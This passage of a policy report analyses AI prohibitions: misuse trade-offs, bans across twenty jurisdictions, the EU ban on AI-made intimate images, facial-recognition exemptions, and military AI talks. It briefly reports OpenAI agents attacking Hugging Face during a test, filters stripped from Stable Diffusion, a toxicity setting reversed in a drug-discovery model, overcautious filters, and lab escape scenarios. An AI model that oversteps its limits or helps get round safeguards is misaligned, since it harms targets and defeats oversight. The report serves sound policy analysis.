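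Users know the context, which developers usually don't. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that a question about how to hack a particular network might come from a criminal or from the staff who protect it. A school that installs emotion recognition software, by contrast, knows whose faces the software will analyze.

Mistakes do more harm when the rule binds developers. If an authority wrongly fines one school, that school can appeal and others carry on, but a developer that blocks a harmless request blocks it for everyone. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not generate an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. The effects can also reach other countries, because when a rule requires changes to the model itself and not just to its paperwork, a company may find it cheapest to supply the altered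 model everywhere. But a developer's failure to prevent harm also affects everyone, while a school's failure affects only its own pupils.

Lawmakers can also make someone pay for harm they did not cause but could have prevented. Under American law, credit card holders can challenge unauthorised charges above 50 dollars. Anderljung and Hazell point out that this gives banks a reason to invest in security. The same reasoning supports making developers pay for misuse they could cheaply have prevented.

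### Weighing prevented misuse against lost uses

Anderljung and Hazell, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide misuse into steps they call the Misuse Chain. Someone obtains the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse harms people, and others respond. A government can intervene at any step. Early measures tend to be blunt because nobody yet knows what the person will do. Later ones can depend on what the person made and how they used it. This is partly why police mostly punish crimes after the event instead of denying people the means to commit them.

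They use "restricting capabilities" to mean more than capability red lines. The term also covers rules on who may use a model, filters on its output, and limits on computer chips or the chemicals an attacker would need.

Almost any measure that stops misuse also stops some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

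Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the value it destroys. One sentence in the paper defines targetedness with uses in the numerator, but the rest of the argument only makes sense with misuses there.

Suppose an image generator receives 10,000 legitimate requests a day, plus ten for fake nudes of real people. Each legitimate image is worth one unit and each fake nude does 200 units of harm, so the value ratio is 0.2. The table compares three measures, again with invented figures.

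| Measure | Misuses prevented | Uses lost | Harm prevented | Value lost | Trade-off | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for users | 3 | 10 | 600 | 10 | 60 | 590 |
| A filter | 9 | 200 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | 1,600 |
| Shutting the generator down | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | −8,000 |

Penalties have by far the best ratio, but the filter does more good overall. A lawmaker who looked only at the ratio would choose penalties, which leave seven of the ten victims unprotected. Shutting down the generator prevents one more misuse than the filter but also blocks another 9,800 ordinary uses, so it is better only if a single misuse does more harm than losing those uses would. An engineered pandemic could easily do that much harm.

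Anderljung and Hazell think three conditions strengthen the case for restricting capabilities:

- Later measures do not work well enough. Nuclear weapons are hard to defend against and retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to stop them from spreading.
- The harm is very large, either in itself or compared with the benefits. DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from photographs of people, had few benefits to lose.
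- The restriction barely affects good uses. An invisible watermark, for example, helps websites to recognise AI-made images without stopping anyone from making them.

Anderljung and Hazell's hardest case is software for discovering drugs. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that steered one such program away from toxic molecules. Running on a 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest restricting such programs rather than forbidding them. The programs would be offered only as an online service, with a filter for toxic results, a log of who requested what, and an approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures. They also think checks on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more. The two researchers used public data and software, so a determined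 attacker could build a similar program.

The framework covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves out cases like the attack on Hugging Face, in which no user asked the agents to do harm. It also relies on figures that governments rarely have, especially the number of misuses a measure would prevent. It is still useful because it makes supporters of a ban say what they expect people to lose.

### What twenty jurisdictions have forbidden

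Governments outside the United States and China have mostly chosen to bind users. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. They left out rules on defence and national security. They included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to such AI.

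They found 101 such documents and recorded 382 provisions on risk assessment, system evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded where a completed search had found nothing, to distinguish gaps in the law from gaps in their research. Claude helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

Of the 127 prohibitions the search found, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85.

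The gap between use bans and capability limits is wider among rules with legal force. Schwab and colleagues report that about half of the use bans are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability limits. That makes roughly 45 binding use bans and five capability limits. Ten of the 24 capability limits come from the United Arab Emirates, where almost all the rules they found are guidance or strategy.

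The capability limits also have little in common, so existing national law would give diplomats very little on which to build a treaty. No prohibition of any kind specifies a capability level at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. On loss of control, Emirati ethics principles say that AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously, an Australian state's framework deals with self-replication and off switches, and Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.

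Enforcement of a use ban has to wait until someone supplies or uses the system, which may happen well before any harm. An authority can act against emotion recognition in a school as soon as the school switches it on, or earlier, when the company sells it. Schwab and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the emphasis on use that "enforcement waits on harm". Their inference fits private misuse better, because the authorities often learn of it only from a victim, and it also fits bans on outcomes. Many breaches might go unnoticed, since 56 per cent of the prohibitions name no way of detecting one.

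The counts depend partly on how documents are divided, because the team usually made one record for each section. A long list of bans could count once if it was in one section, but several times if it was spread over several. The team also chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warns against generalising from them.

A government can bind foreign developers who want to sell to its citizens. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. South Korea also puts binding duties on developers of large models. Both use the amount of computing used in training to help decide which models are covered. Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model could be subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to Korea's. These duties concern assessing and managing risk and do not ban any capability.

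### The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include this ban. EU governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The law firm Paul, Weiss links the ban to investigations that the Commission and British and Irish regulators opened into AI-made sexual images, such as those from Grok, the AI tool on the social network X.

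EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and other rights groups, objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, because the Act already had a review process for changing its list of prohibitions. The Commission identified the same gap in its review in May, so the objection is to how lawmakers passed the ban rather than to the ban itself.

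Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act sets out the ban's four parts. Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that make or alter child sexual abuse material. Consent is no defence there, but national law can allow exceptions, such as for criminal investigations. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, extends these exceptions to legitimate testing, so companies can check whether their safeguards work.

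Article 5(1a) then explains who breaks the ban. A provider may not supply a system in either of two cases:

- Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or abilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

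A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material. An advertising agency can therefore legally use an image generator with weak safeguards to draw shoes, although the company that supplied the generator may have broken the law. The preamble also excludes material that a deployer makes by accident. The law thus holds each party responsible for what it controls, the provider for the system's design and the deployer for its purpose in using the system.

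Under Article 5(1b), brightening an existing intimate photograph or adding a caption does not count as banned "manipulation", but using AI to remove clothing from it does. This exception does not cover child abuse material.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) summarises the test for providers: "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition." Whether a provider breaches the ban then depends largely on whether its safeguards are adequate. According to the preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. Neither the article nor the preamble gives a number for what is sufficient. If people tried to make such images a million times, a filter that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts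 would still let 1,000 through. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 predate the ban, so for now the preamble is the main guide.

### Three image tools under the test

The simplest case is an app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs. Its intended purpose is forbidden, so the provider breaks the law by supplying it, even before anyone uploads a picture. The provider might try to avoid the ban by selling the app as a tool for trying on clothes, because the Act judges intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. But if the app readily undresses people and has no proper safeguards, it still falls under the second case. An app that makes intimate images of consenting adults can be lawful if it reliably collects proof of consent from the person shown. A box that the user ticks would probably not be enough.

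The ban binds both providers and deployers, but the AI Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and they are the undressing app's most likely users. A man who uses the app at home on a photograph of his neighbour does not breach the Act, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

A general image generator with filters has a lawful purpose, but its provider can foresee that some users will ask for nude images of real people. Whether the provider can lawfully supply it depends on the safeguards. The law firm William Fry thinks a provider that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. One user finding a clever way round the filters does not prove a breach, since the law does not require perfect safeguards, but a provider that ignores repeated reports of the same trick probably does break the law.

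Fear of a large fine may also lead companies to block too much. The preamble leaves medical images and much nude art outside the ban, but a cautious company could refuse to make them anyway. Anderljung and Hazell warned in 2023 that filters on image requests would probably block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. They gave the example of a filter that rejects "breast stroke" but allows violent pictures described indirectly. Filters have probably improved, but the law punishes only the failure to block, so companies still have a reason to refuse requests when in doubt.

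A model that anyone can download and run without filters is the hardest case. The Act exempts most free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 5. If the download works as a complete system and readily makes the forbidden material, supplying it is illegal. Adding a filter that users can easily remove would not help much. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, which is not a significant technical change. The publisher would do better to remove sexual images from the training data, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did for version 2.0. Someone would then have to retrain the model to restore the ability, and if they released the retrained version as a product, they would probably count as its provider and be responsible for it.

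Two gaps remain for downloadable models. The ban refers to AI systems, so a publisher who releases only the weights might argue that the provider is whoever adds the software to run them. The Act also defines supply on the market as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so the ban might not cover a hobbyist who uploads a model. The publisher also cannot control copies that people have already downloaded. The preamble seems to allow for this, because it calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system.

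Whether the ban applies also depends on where the system is sold. EDRi complains that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. A European company that sells an undressing app only to customers outside the EU could cause the same harm to people the ban does not protect.

### Scraped faces and AI that passes for human

The EU's ban on scraping faces also binds both suppliers and users, but it has no safeguards test. A company breaks it by supplying or using a system specifically for building a face database through indiscriminate scraping. A firm that sells a general tool for copying web pages does not have to stop its customers from collecting faces with it, even if the firm can foresee that some will.

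The scraping ban resembles a limit on capability in that it restricts what every later user can do. Face recognition can identify a stranger only if the stranger's face is already in a database, and the ban stops companies from building huge ones. The ban covers only creating or expanding a database, however, so searches of existing databases would need a separate rule.

Proposals against AI that poses as a human are much less developed. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists human impersonation among its examples of red lines, but Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant provision in their twenty jurisdictions. That provision, a non-binding guideline from the United Arab Emirates, recommends a notice where a system can convincingly impersonate a human. Like the EU's image ban, it combines a test of what a system can do with a safeguard, but here the safeguard is only a notice.

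This combination makes sense because a ban on the ability alone would cover almost any fluent chatbot, and a ban on deceptive use alone would be hard to enforce against fraudsters, who can hide or work from abroad. A notice is a small burden for honest companies, and there is some evidence that they will accept one. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, following a consumer agency recommendation that the industry had at first resisted. Fraudsters would remove the notice, so a notice alone would do little to stop them.

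### Would a safeguards test work for weapons?

The Beijing scientists wanted to rule out any system that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction. A government could instead borrow the EU's wording and forbid companies to supply a system if such help is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. Biologists could keep a useful model, but its developer would have to safeguard it adequately. The promise AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 also depends on safeguards, but each company judges its own, whereas regulators apply the EU's test.

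The first problem with the analogy to images is that people can tolerate fewer failures from a weapons filter. A fake nude can do serious and lasting harm to the person it shows, but a single failure of a weapons filter might contribute to thousands of deaths. "Sufficiently reduce" is too vague a standard for weapons. The reference to the state of the art is also a weakness, because a company could comply by matching the best safeguards in the industry even if people regularly got round all of them. A version for weapons would need a fixed limit on failures and independent tests before release. It would have to bar the release of any system that exceeded the limit, even if no company could meet it.

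A breach would also be harder to recognise. An inspector can request an image, check whether it shows a naked person, and repeat the request to see whether the result is reproducible. But no single answer about growing cells amounts to a weapon, and a patient user could spread the questions over several months and models. Even the 2026 laboratory trial left the size of the uplift unclear, and a regulator could not run such a trial for every new model.

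The EU's test also expects providers to correct misuse that someone reports. People who discover fake nudes of themselves have good reason to report them, but someone planning a biological attack will keep quiet, so the provider might not learn of the misuse until the attack happens. Safeguards outside the model would therefore matter more for weapons than for images. If chemical suppliers screen orders and developers log suspicious requests, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest, the authorities have another chance to stop an attacker who gets past the filter.

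Another problem is that the EU's ban on providers begins only when they supply the system. That works fairly well for stopping a model from helping people build weapons, because outsiders need access to the model, although thieves could steal it before release. It works badly for self-replication and hacking, because a model could do either before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. A safeguards test for those dangers would therefore have to apply inside the laboratory, from the first time anyone runs the model with access to tools.

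For weapons uplift, the test could probably work for models that a company keeps on its own servers, if it opens the most sensitive functions only to users it has checked. A company that publishes a model's weights can't check users, and others can remove its filters. It could comply only by making sure that the model lacked the ability and that nobody could easily restore it. A strict safeguards test would therefore amount to a capability red line for openly released models.

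## Exemptions for police, armed forces and national security

An exemption can make a ban ineffective if it covers the people most likely to do what the ban forbids. The EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition runs this risk because it applies only to law enforcement and lists situations in which police may still use the technology. The Act does not apply to armed forces or security services at all.

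### When EU police may scan a crowd

Article 5(1)(h) forbids the police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in places open to the public. The ban covers only use, so a company may still sell the system. "Real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the search.

The amended text published by Osborne Clarke allows live scanning where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

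- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These permissions apply only in member states that pass their own law allowing live use, and the ban is total elsewhere. A state's law may allow fewer purposes than the Act does.

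Suppose police in a country with such a law believe a kidnapper is taking a child through a railway station. Before scanning, they have to assess the effects on people's rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. The permission may cover only the time, area and searching strictly necessary for the case. In an emergency, the police can start scanning first and apply within 24 hours, but if permission is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They have to notify two regulators of each use, and they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on a match.

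These rules are demanding as written. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", so it would be hard to justify scanning for everyone a city's police want to find.

The list of crimes is looser. It has 16 entries, including a general reference to environmental crime, according to Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Seven governments, including France and Italy, had pressed for a longer list. Public scrutiny is also limited, because the yearly reports that the European Commission must publish contain only aggregated data. Readers might learn how often judges gave approval, but they could not tell whether it was justified.

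### The weaker rule for recorded footage

When the police search recordings, Article 26(10) applies instead, and it asks for much less.

| | Live scanning | Searching recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| National law needed first | Yes | No, though a country may set stricter rules |
| Permission | Before use, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | Requested before use or within 48 hours |
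| Searches that need no permission | None | The first identification of an unknown suspect |
| Yearly reports | National regulators to the Commission, which publishes totals | Police to national regulators |

The exemption for a first identification matters most. It applies when the search starts from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence", which would presumably include a bank camera's picture of a fraudster. Kimberlee Williams and Angela Lipps were jailed in America after searches of this kind produced false matches. In the EU, no judge would have to approve such a search, but the Act forbids the police to act on the match alone. That rule might have protected both women if officers had obeyed it.

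The Act also prohibits untargeted searches of recordings. Police could not lawfully run footage of an entire march through facial recognition software just to see who attended. But if someone at the march broke a window, police would have a link to a crime, and the dispute would be over how many faces they needed to search. People who fear being recognised have as much reason to stay at home whether the software identifies them during the march or days later. These limits are part of the Act's high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027.

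### How national security came to be outside the Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes any AI system supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", including by private contractors. The Act's conditions on live biometric identification don't apply to an excluded system, so nobody has to get a judge's approval, register the system or report its use.

Maggiore and colleagues, of the journalism group Investigate Europe, traced the exclusion through more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, the French representative said that "the exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover every authority acting for national security, not only the military. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported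 the French position. A source in the European Parliament called the battle "one of the toughest" and said that Parliament had lost it. *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), from the rights group ENAR, warned during the negotiations that a blanket exemption would let authorities claim that ordinary policing and border control should also be exempt from the Act's protections.

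The minutes are better evidence of what governments asked for than of what the final text permits. The journalists probably claim too much when they write that the police could now freely use AI surveillance on a climate demonstration if they had national security concerns. The word "exclusively" suggests otherwise, because a camera network also used to find thieves does not serve national security alone. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the EU's highest court reads the national security exception very restrictively and expects governments to justify invoking it.

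The best argument for the exclusion is secrecy. A security service following a suspected spy has good reason not to tell two civilian regulators where its cameras are. EU governments also regard national security as their own responsibility, and the Act expressly preserves their powers over it. But the need for secrecy does not rule out approval by a judge. Many countries already ask judges to approve phone taps in secret, and the same judges could approve face searches.

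Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that constitutional oversight mostly starts after the violation, and that the people affected often can't complain. She seems closer to the truth, at least for secret surveillance, because someone who never learns that a camera identified them can't ask a court whether the purpose really was national security.

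### Hungary's law on banned marches

Hungary first allowed its police to use facial recognition in 2016, against terrorists and international criminals. In March 2025 its parliament took one week to let police also use it on people at demonstrations, as Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) recounts. The software compares faces with pictures from identity cards, driving licences, passports, migration files and criminal records, so most Hungarians are already in the database. Viktor Orbán's government had banned Pride marches, citing child protection, and anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to 550 euros, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance*.

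Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the European Parliament's group monitoring the AI Act, called the plan illegal. If the police scanned the march live, he was surely right, because identifying people for walking in a parade is not one of the three permitted purposes, and a 550-euro fine is far below the required four-year prison sentence. If they filmed the march and searched the recording later, Article 5 would not prohibit it, and the rules on recordings were not yet in force. Hungary had not claimed a national security purpose, but Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* argues that it easily could have.

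The police brought no proceedings against people who joined the 2025 march. Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told an audience in Budapest that the cameras had still had an effect, because people now knew they could be identified later if they took part.

Orbán lost power in April 2026, and Szabó said the surveillance law could be repealed as quickly as it was passed. By September the new government had not changed it, according to Qubit. In October parliament repealed the ban on "promoting" homosexuality to minors. Human Rights Watch had warned a month earlier that the bill left in place other provisions that authorities had used to prohibit Pride, as Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reported.

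### Britain expands first and legislates second

Britain is outside the EU and has no ban on live facial recognition, so its police need no exemption. In January 2026 the government announced that it would raise the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50, according to The Independent's *Live facial recognition nationwide rollout amid major policing reforms*. London's Metropolitan Police plans to put cameras on lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In April the High Court dismissed a challenge to the force's policy, finding that the policy put sufficient legal limits on the technology.

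A six-month trial of fixed facial-recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, gives the police a strong case. According to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, the police made over 170 arrests, and the system produced one false alert, which did not lead to an arrest. If those figures are right, errors are a poor reason to object to this system. The police also credit the cameras with a fall in crime, but that is less certain because crime can fall for many reasons and the force was judging its own trial.

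Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. That is roughly one arrest for every 15,600 faces, compared with one for every 2,800 in Croydon. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the Hampshire operations "completely disproportionate", an objection that would apply even if the system made no errors.

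On 4 November 2026 the UK government set out its plan for a law in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The law would give specific powers and duties to the bodies allowed to use the technology, and create a new independent body to monitor them. The monitoring body could pause deployments, and police forces would have to show independent test results on bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Big Brother Watch replied that the promised codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached", and asked the government to halt the expansion until the safeguards exist.

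Twelve rights groups had asked for a rule much closer to the EU's. They wanted the law to limit live scanning to threats to life, serious crimes, and missing or trafficked people, and to require a judge or independent authority to approve each deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*.

A list of that kind would have settled an argument that began the same month. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, had told the BBC that she would not expect the police to use live facial recognition over an unpaid parking fine, but the Home Office also plans to use it for "general immigration enforcement". Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which is a civil matter. The Home Office said the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner would oversee this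 use. The commissioner said nobody had consulted him and immigration was outside his remit.

Hungary broadened its permitted uses by statute and Britain is broadening its own by policy, which gives some support to critics who predicted that exceptions would grow. This doesn't show that exceptions are always a mistake, because some are harder to widen than others. To scan for visa overstayers, a government bound by the EU's rule would have to change a law that 27 countries share or openly break it, while a ministry that writes its own policy could quickly authorize the scanning itself.

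### Would armed forces accept a red line?

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote that no AI system should cross their red lines, which, read literally, includes military systems. Governments have been more careful. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call addressed their demands for testing to companies. If the EU added a capability red line to the AI Act, the current Article 2(3) would exempt any system that a laboratory supplied only to an army.

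The long negotiation over autonomous weapons is the best available guide to what limits on military AI states would accept. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, so whoever launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A treaty on them would bind the same military leaders as a red line on AI capabilities, though it would limit what armies let machines decide rather than what an AI model is able to do.

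Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the others. The UN secretary-general had asked states to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

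UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Countries agreed instead to spend two years developing an "instrument" and to decide later whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any of the 128 member states can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible.

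Armies are using autonomous weapons. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Its operators had sent it towards the area, but onboard software reportedly chose what to strike, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*. The drone ran on an Nvidia chip that was not designed for weapons.

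States sometimes give up weapons, and the convention under which they met in Geneva already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. But the countries that refused binding rules this time include some of the strongest military powers, and a treaty without them would not cover many of the weapons it was meant to control. Governments can be just as unwilling to accept limits from a supplier, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense showed.

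### What American and Chinese experts propose

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai have suggested limits that apply to armed forces from the start. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that began in 2019. They published their proposals shortly before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

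Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since they could otherwise sign the same text but allow very different levels of AI autonomy.

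They worry that one country's defensive AI could react to suspicious activity and the other country's systems could mistake the reaction for aggression and strike back, leaving both governments a few minutes to work out what happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such moments. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing hotline, because Chinese officials did not take American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

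Neither government had endorsed the proposals when they appeared. The proposals still have a better chance of being adopted than most red lines, because each country gains from the limit on the other and gives up very little. They build on the two countries' 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons and share its limitation, since both militaries could keep building systems able to attack nuclear command as long as a person ordered the attack.

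### Where an exemption does more damage

Exemptions from use bans are more common and much better documented than exemptions from capability red lines, but the latter could do more harm. If France lets its police scan crowds, people in France lose some privacy, but people in Finland keep whatever protection Finnish law gives them, and Finland has no reason to copy France. If military laboratories are exempt from a capability red line, however, a government that suspects its rival of building a forbidden system will want one too.

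An AI system that escaped from one exempt laboratory could also affect people everywhere, including in countries that had obeyed the rule completely. In a hypothetical case where five military laboratories are exempt and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of a system that can spread by itself, the chance that at least one loses control within ten years is about 40 per cent.

The damage an exemption does depends on the capability it covers. A model that helps novices design a pathogen adds less danger in a guarded state laboratory than on the open internet. An exemption for self-replication would be the most dangerous, but armies have least reason to demand it because they gain little from software that nobody can call back. The conflict is sharpest over hacking, because armies want systems that can break into an enemy's networks, but OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026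 that such systems can attack the wrong target during a test.

A state that will not give up AI for hacking could still accept rules on how its laboratories contain these systems. It could keep them off outside networks during tests, let inspectors with security clearance check the isolation, and promise to warn other governments immediately if a system escaped. These rules would let its army keep most of the hacking ability it wants, while addressing the danger that an escaped system would pose to other countries as well as its own.

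## How breaches of use bans are found and punished

A use ban achieves little if nobody discovers breaches or can punish them. Official records have exposed many improper uses of AI, and lawsuits and regulators have stopped some of them. Most completed cases concern facial recognition. Courts and regulators usually relied on privacy, equality or consumer law in these cases, because no ban written for AI applied. The cases are still the best guide to how the EU's newer bans might work.

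### When police ask the force next door

An officer can run a face search at a desk in seconds, so outsiders won't see a breach of a city's ban on police facial recognition and have to rely on records. Procurement files show what a police force has bought, search logs show who looked for whom, and public registers list the systems an authority says it uses. Journalists and campaigners can obtain some of these records, along with officers' emails, through public records requests.

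San Francisco's 2019 ordinance bars city departments from using face recognition or information obtained from it, so asking another police force to run a search is also a breach. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. The police had listed the requests in a summary for the city's board of supervisors, and a spokesman acknowledged that they violated the ordinance. The city did not penalize the department.

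The Post also found that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force after their city's 2020 ban. One Austin officer who had been sent a set of photographs replied by email, "That's him!" The Post learned of the searches from records requests and confidential sources.

Both figures are minimums because they count only recorded requests. If an officer phones a friend in the next county to ask for a search, the call leaves no written record, so a records request won't reveal it. The friend's force may log the search, but it has no reason to share that log with a city whose ban doesn't apply to it.

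Procurement files don't include software that nobody paid for. In 2021 BuzzFeed News published data on Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs from the internet and lets police search them by face. The data showed that employees of 1,803 public bodies had used or tried the software before March 2020, many of them on free trials and some without their superiors' knowledge.

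Records also fail when officials leave things out. In 2022 New Orleans replaced its ban with a rule that allowed face searches for suspects in violent crimes and required the police to report those searches to the city council. But the Washington Post revealed in 2025 that a private camera network had begun sending officers live alerts in 2023. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, none of which appeared in the reports to the council.

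Search logs are more useful if someone checks them. For *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), Clare Garvie and two colleagues at Georgetown University asked more than 100 American police forces for records. They found that 52 had used face recognition. Nine of those said they audited searches for misuse, but only one produced documents showing that its audits worked. Practice has probably improved since then, but the New Orleans case suggests that a duty to report is weak when the police alone decide what goes into the report.

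Nobody registers a system they know to be illegal, so public registers can help expose a breach mainly when an operator wrongly believes a banned system is lawful.

### Suing over a face scan

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 when South Wales Police were scanning faces from a van. He encountered the cameras again at a protest three months later. The software almost immediately deleted the faces of people who were not on a watchlist, so Bridges had no record that it had scanned him, but the police did not dispute his right to sue.

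In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that the force's use of facial recognition was unlawful. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. Its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected Bridges's claim that the scanning was a disproportionate intrusion on him, and they awarded him a declaration rather than money.

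The police could fix all of these faults with better policies and tests, and that is roughly what happened. The High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in April 2026, and British forces now scan far more faces than they did in 2020. A court that objects to missing rules can improve how police use a technology, but it will not stop them using it unless a law bans it.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a harder problem of proof in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of his journey on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his protest.

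Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges in Strasbourg took this difficulty into account, noting that the government had neither explicitly denied using the technology nor offered another explanation for how the police found him so quickly. They concluded that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages.

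This precedent is useful because it stops a government from defeating every claim by keeping no records. But it did little to help Glukhin, because Russia had left the court's system in 2022 and passed a law against carrying out its newer judgments.

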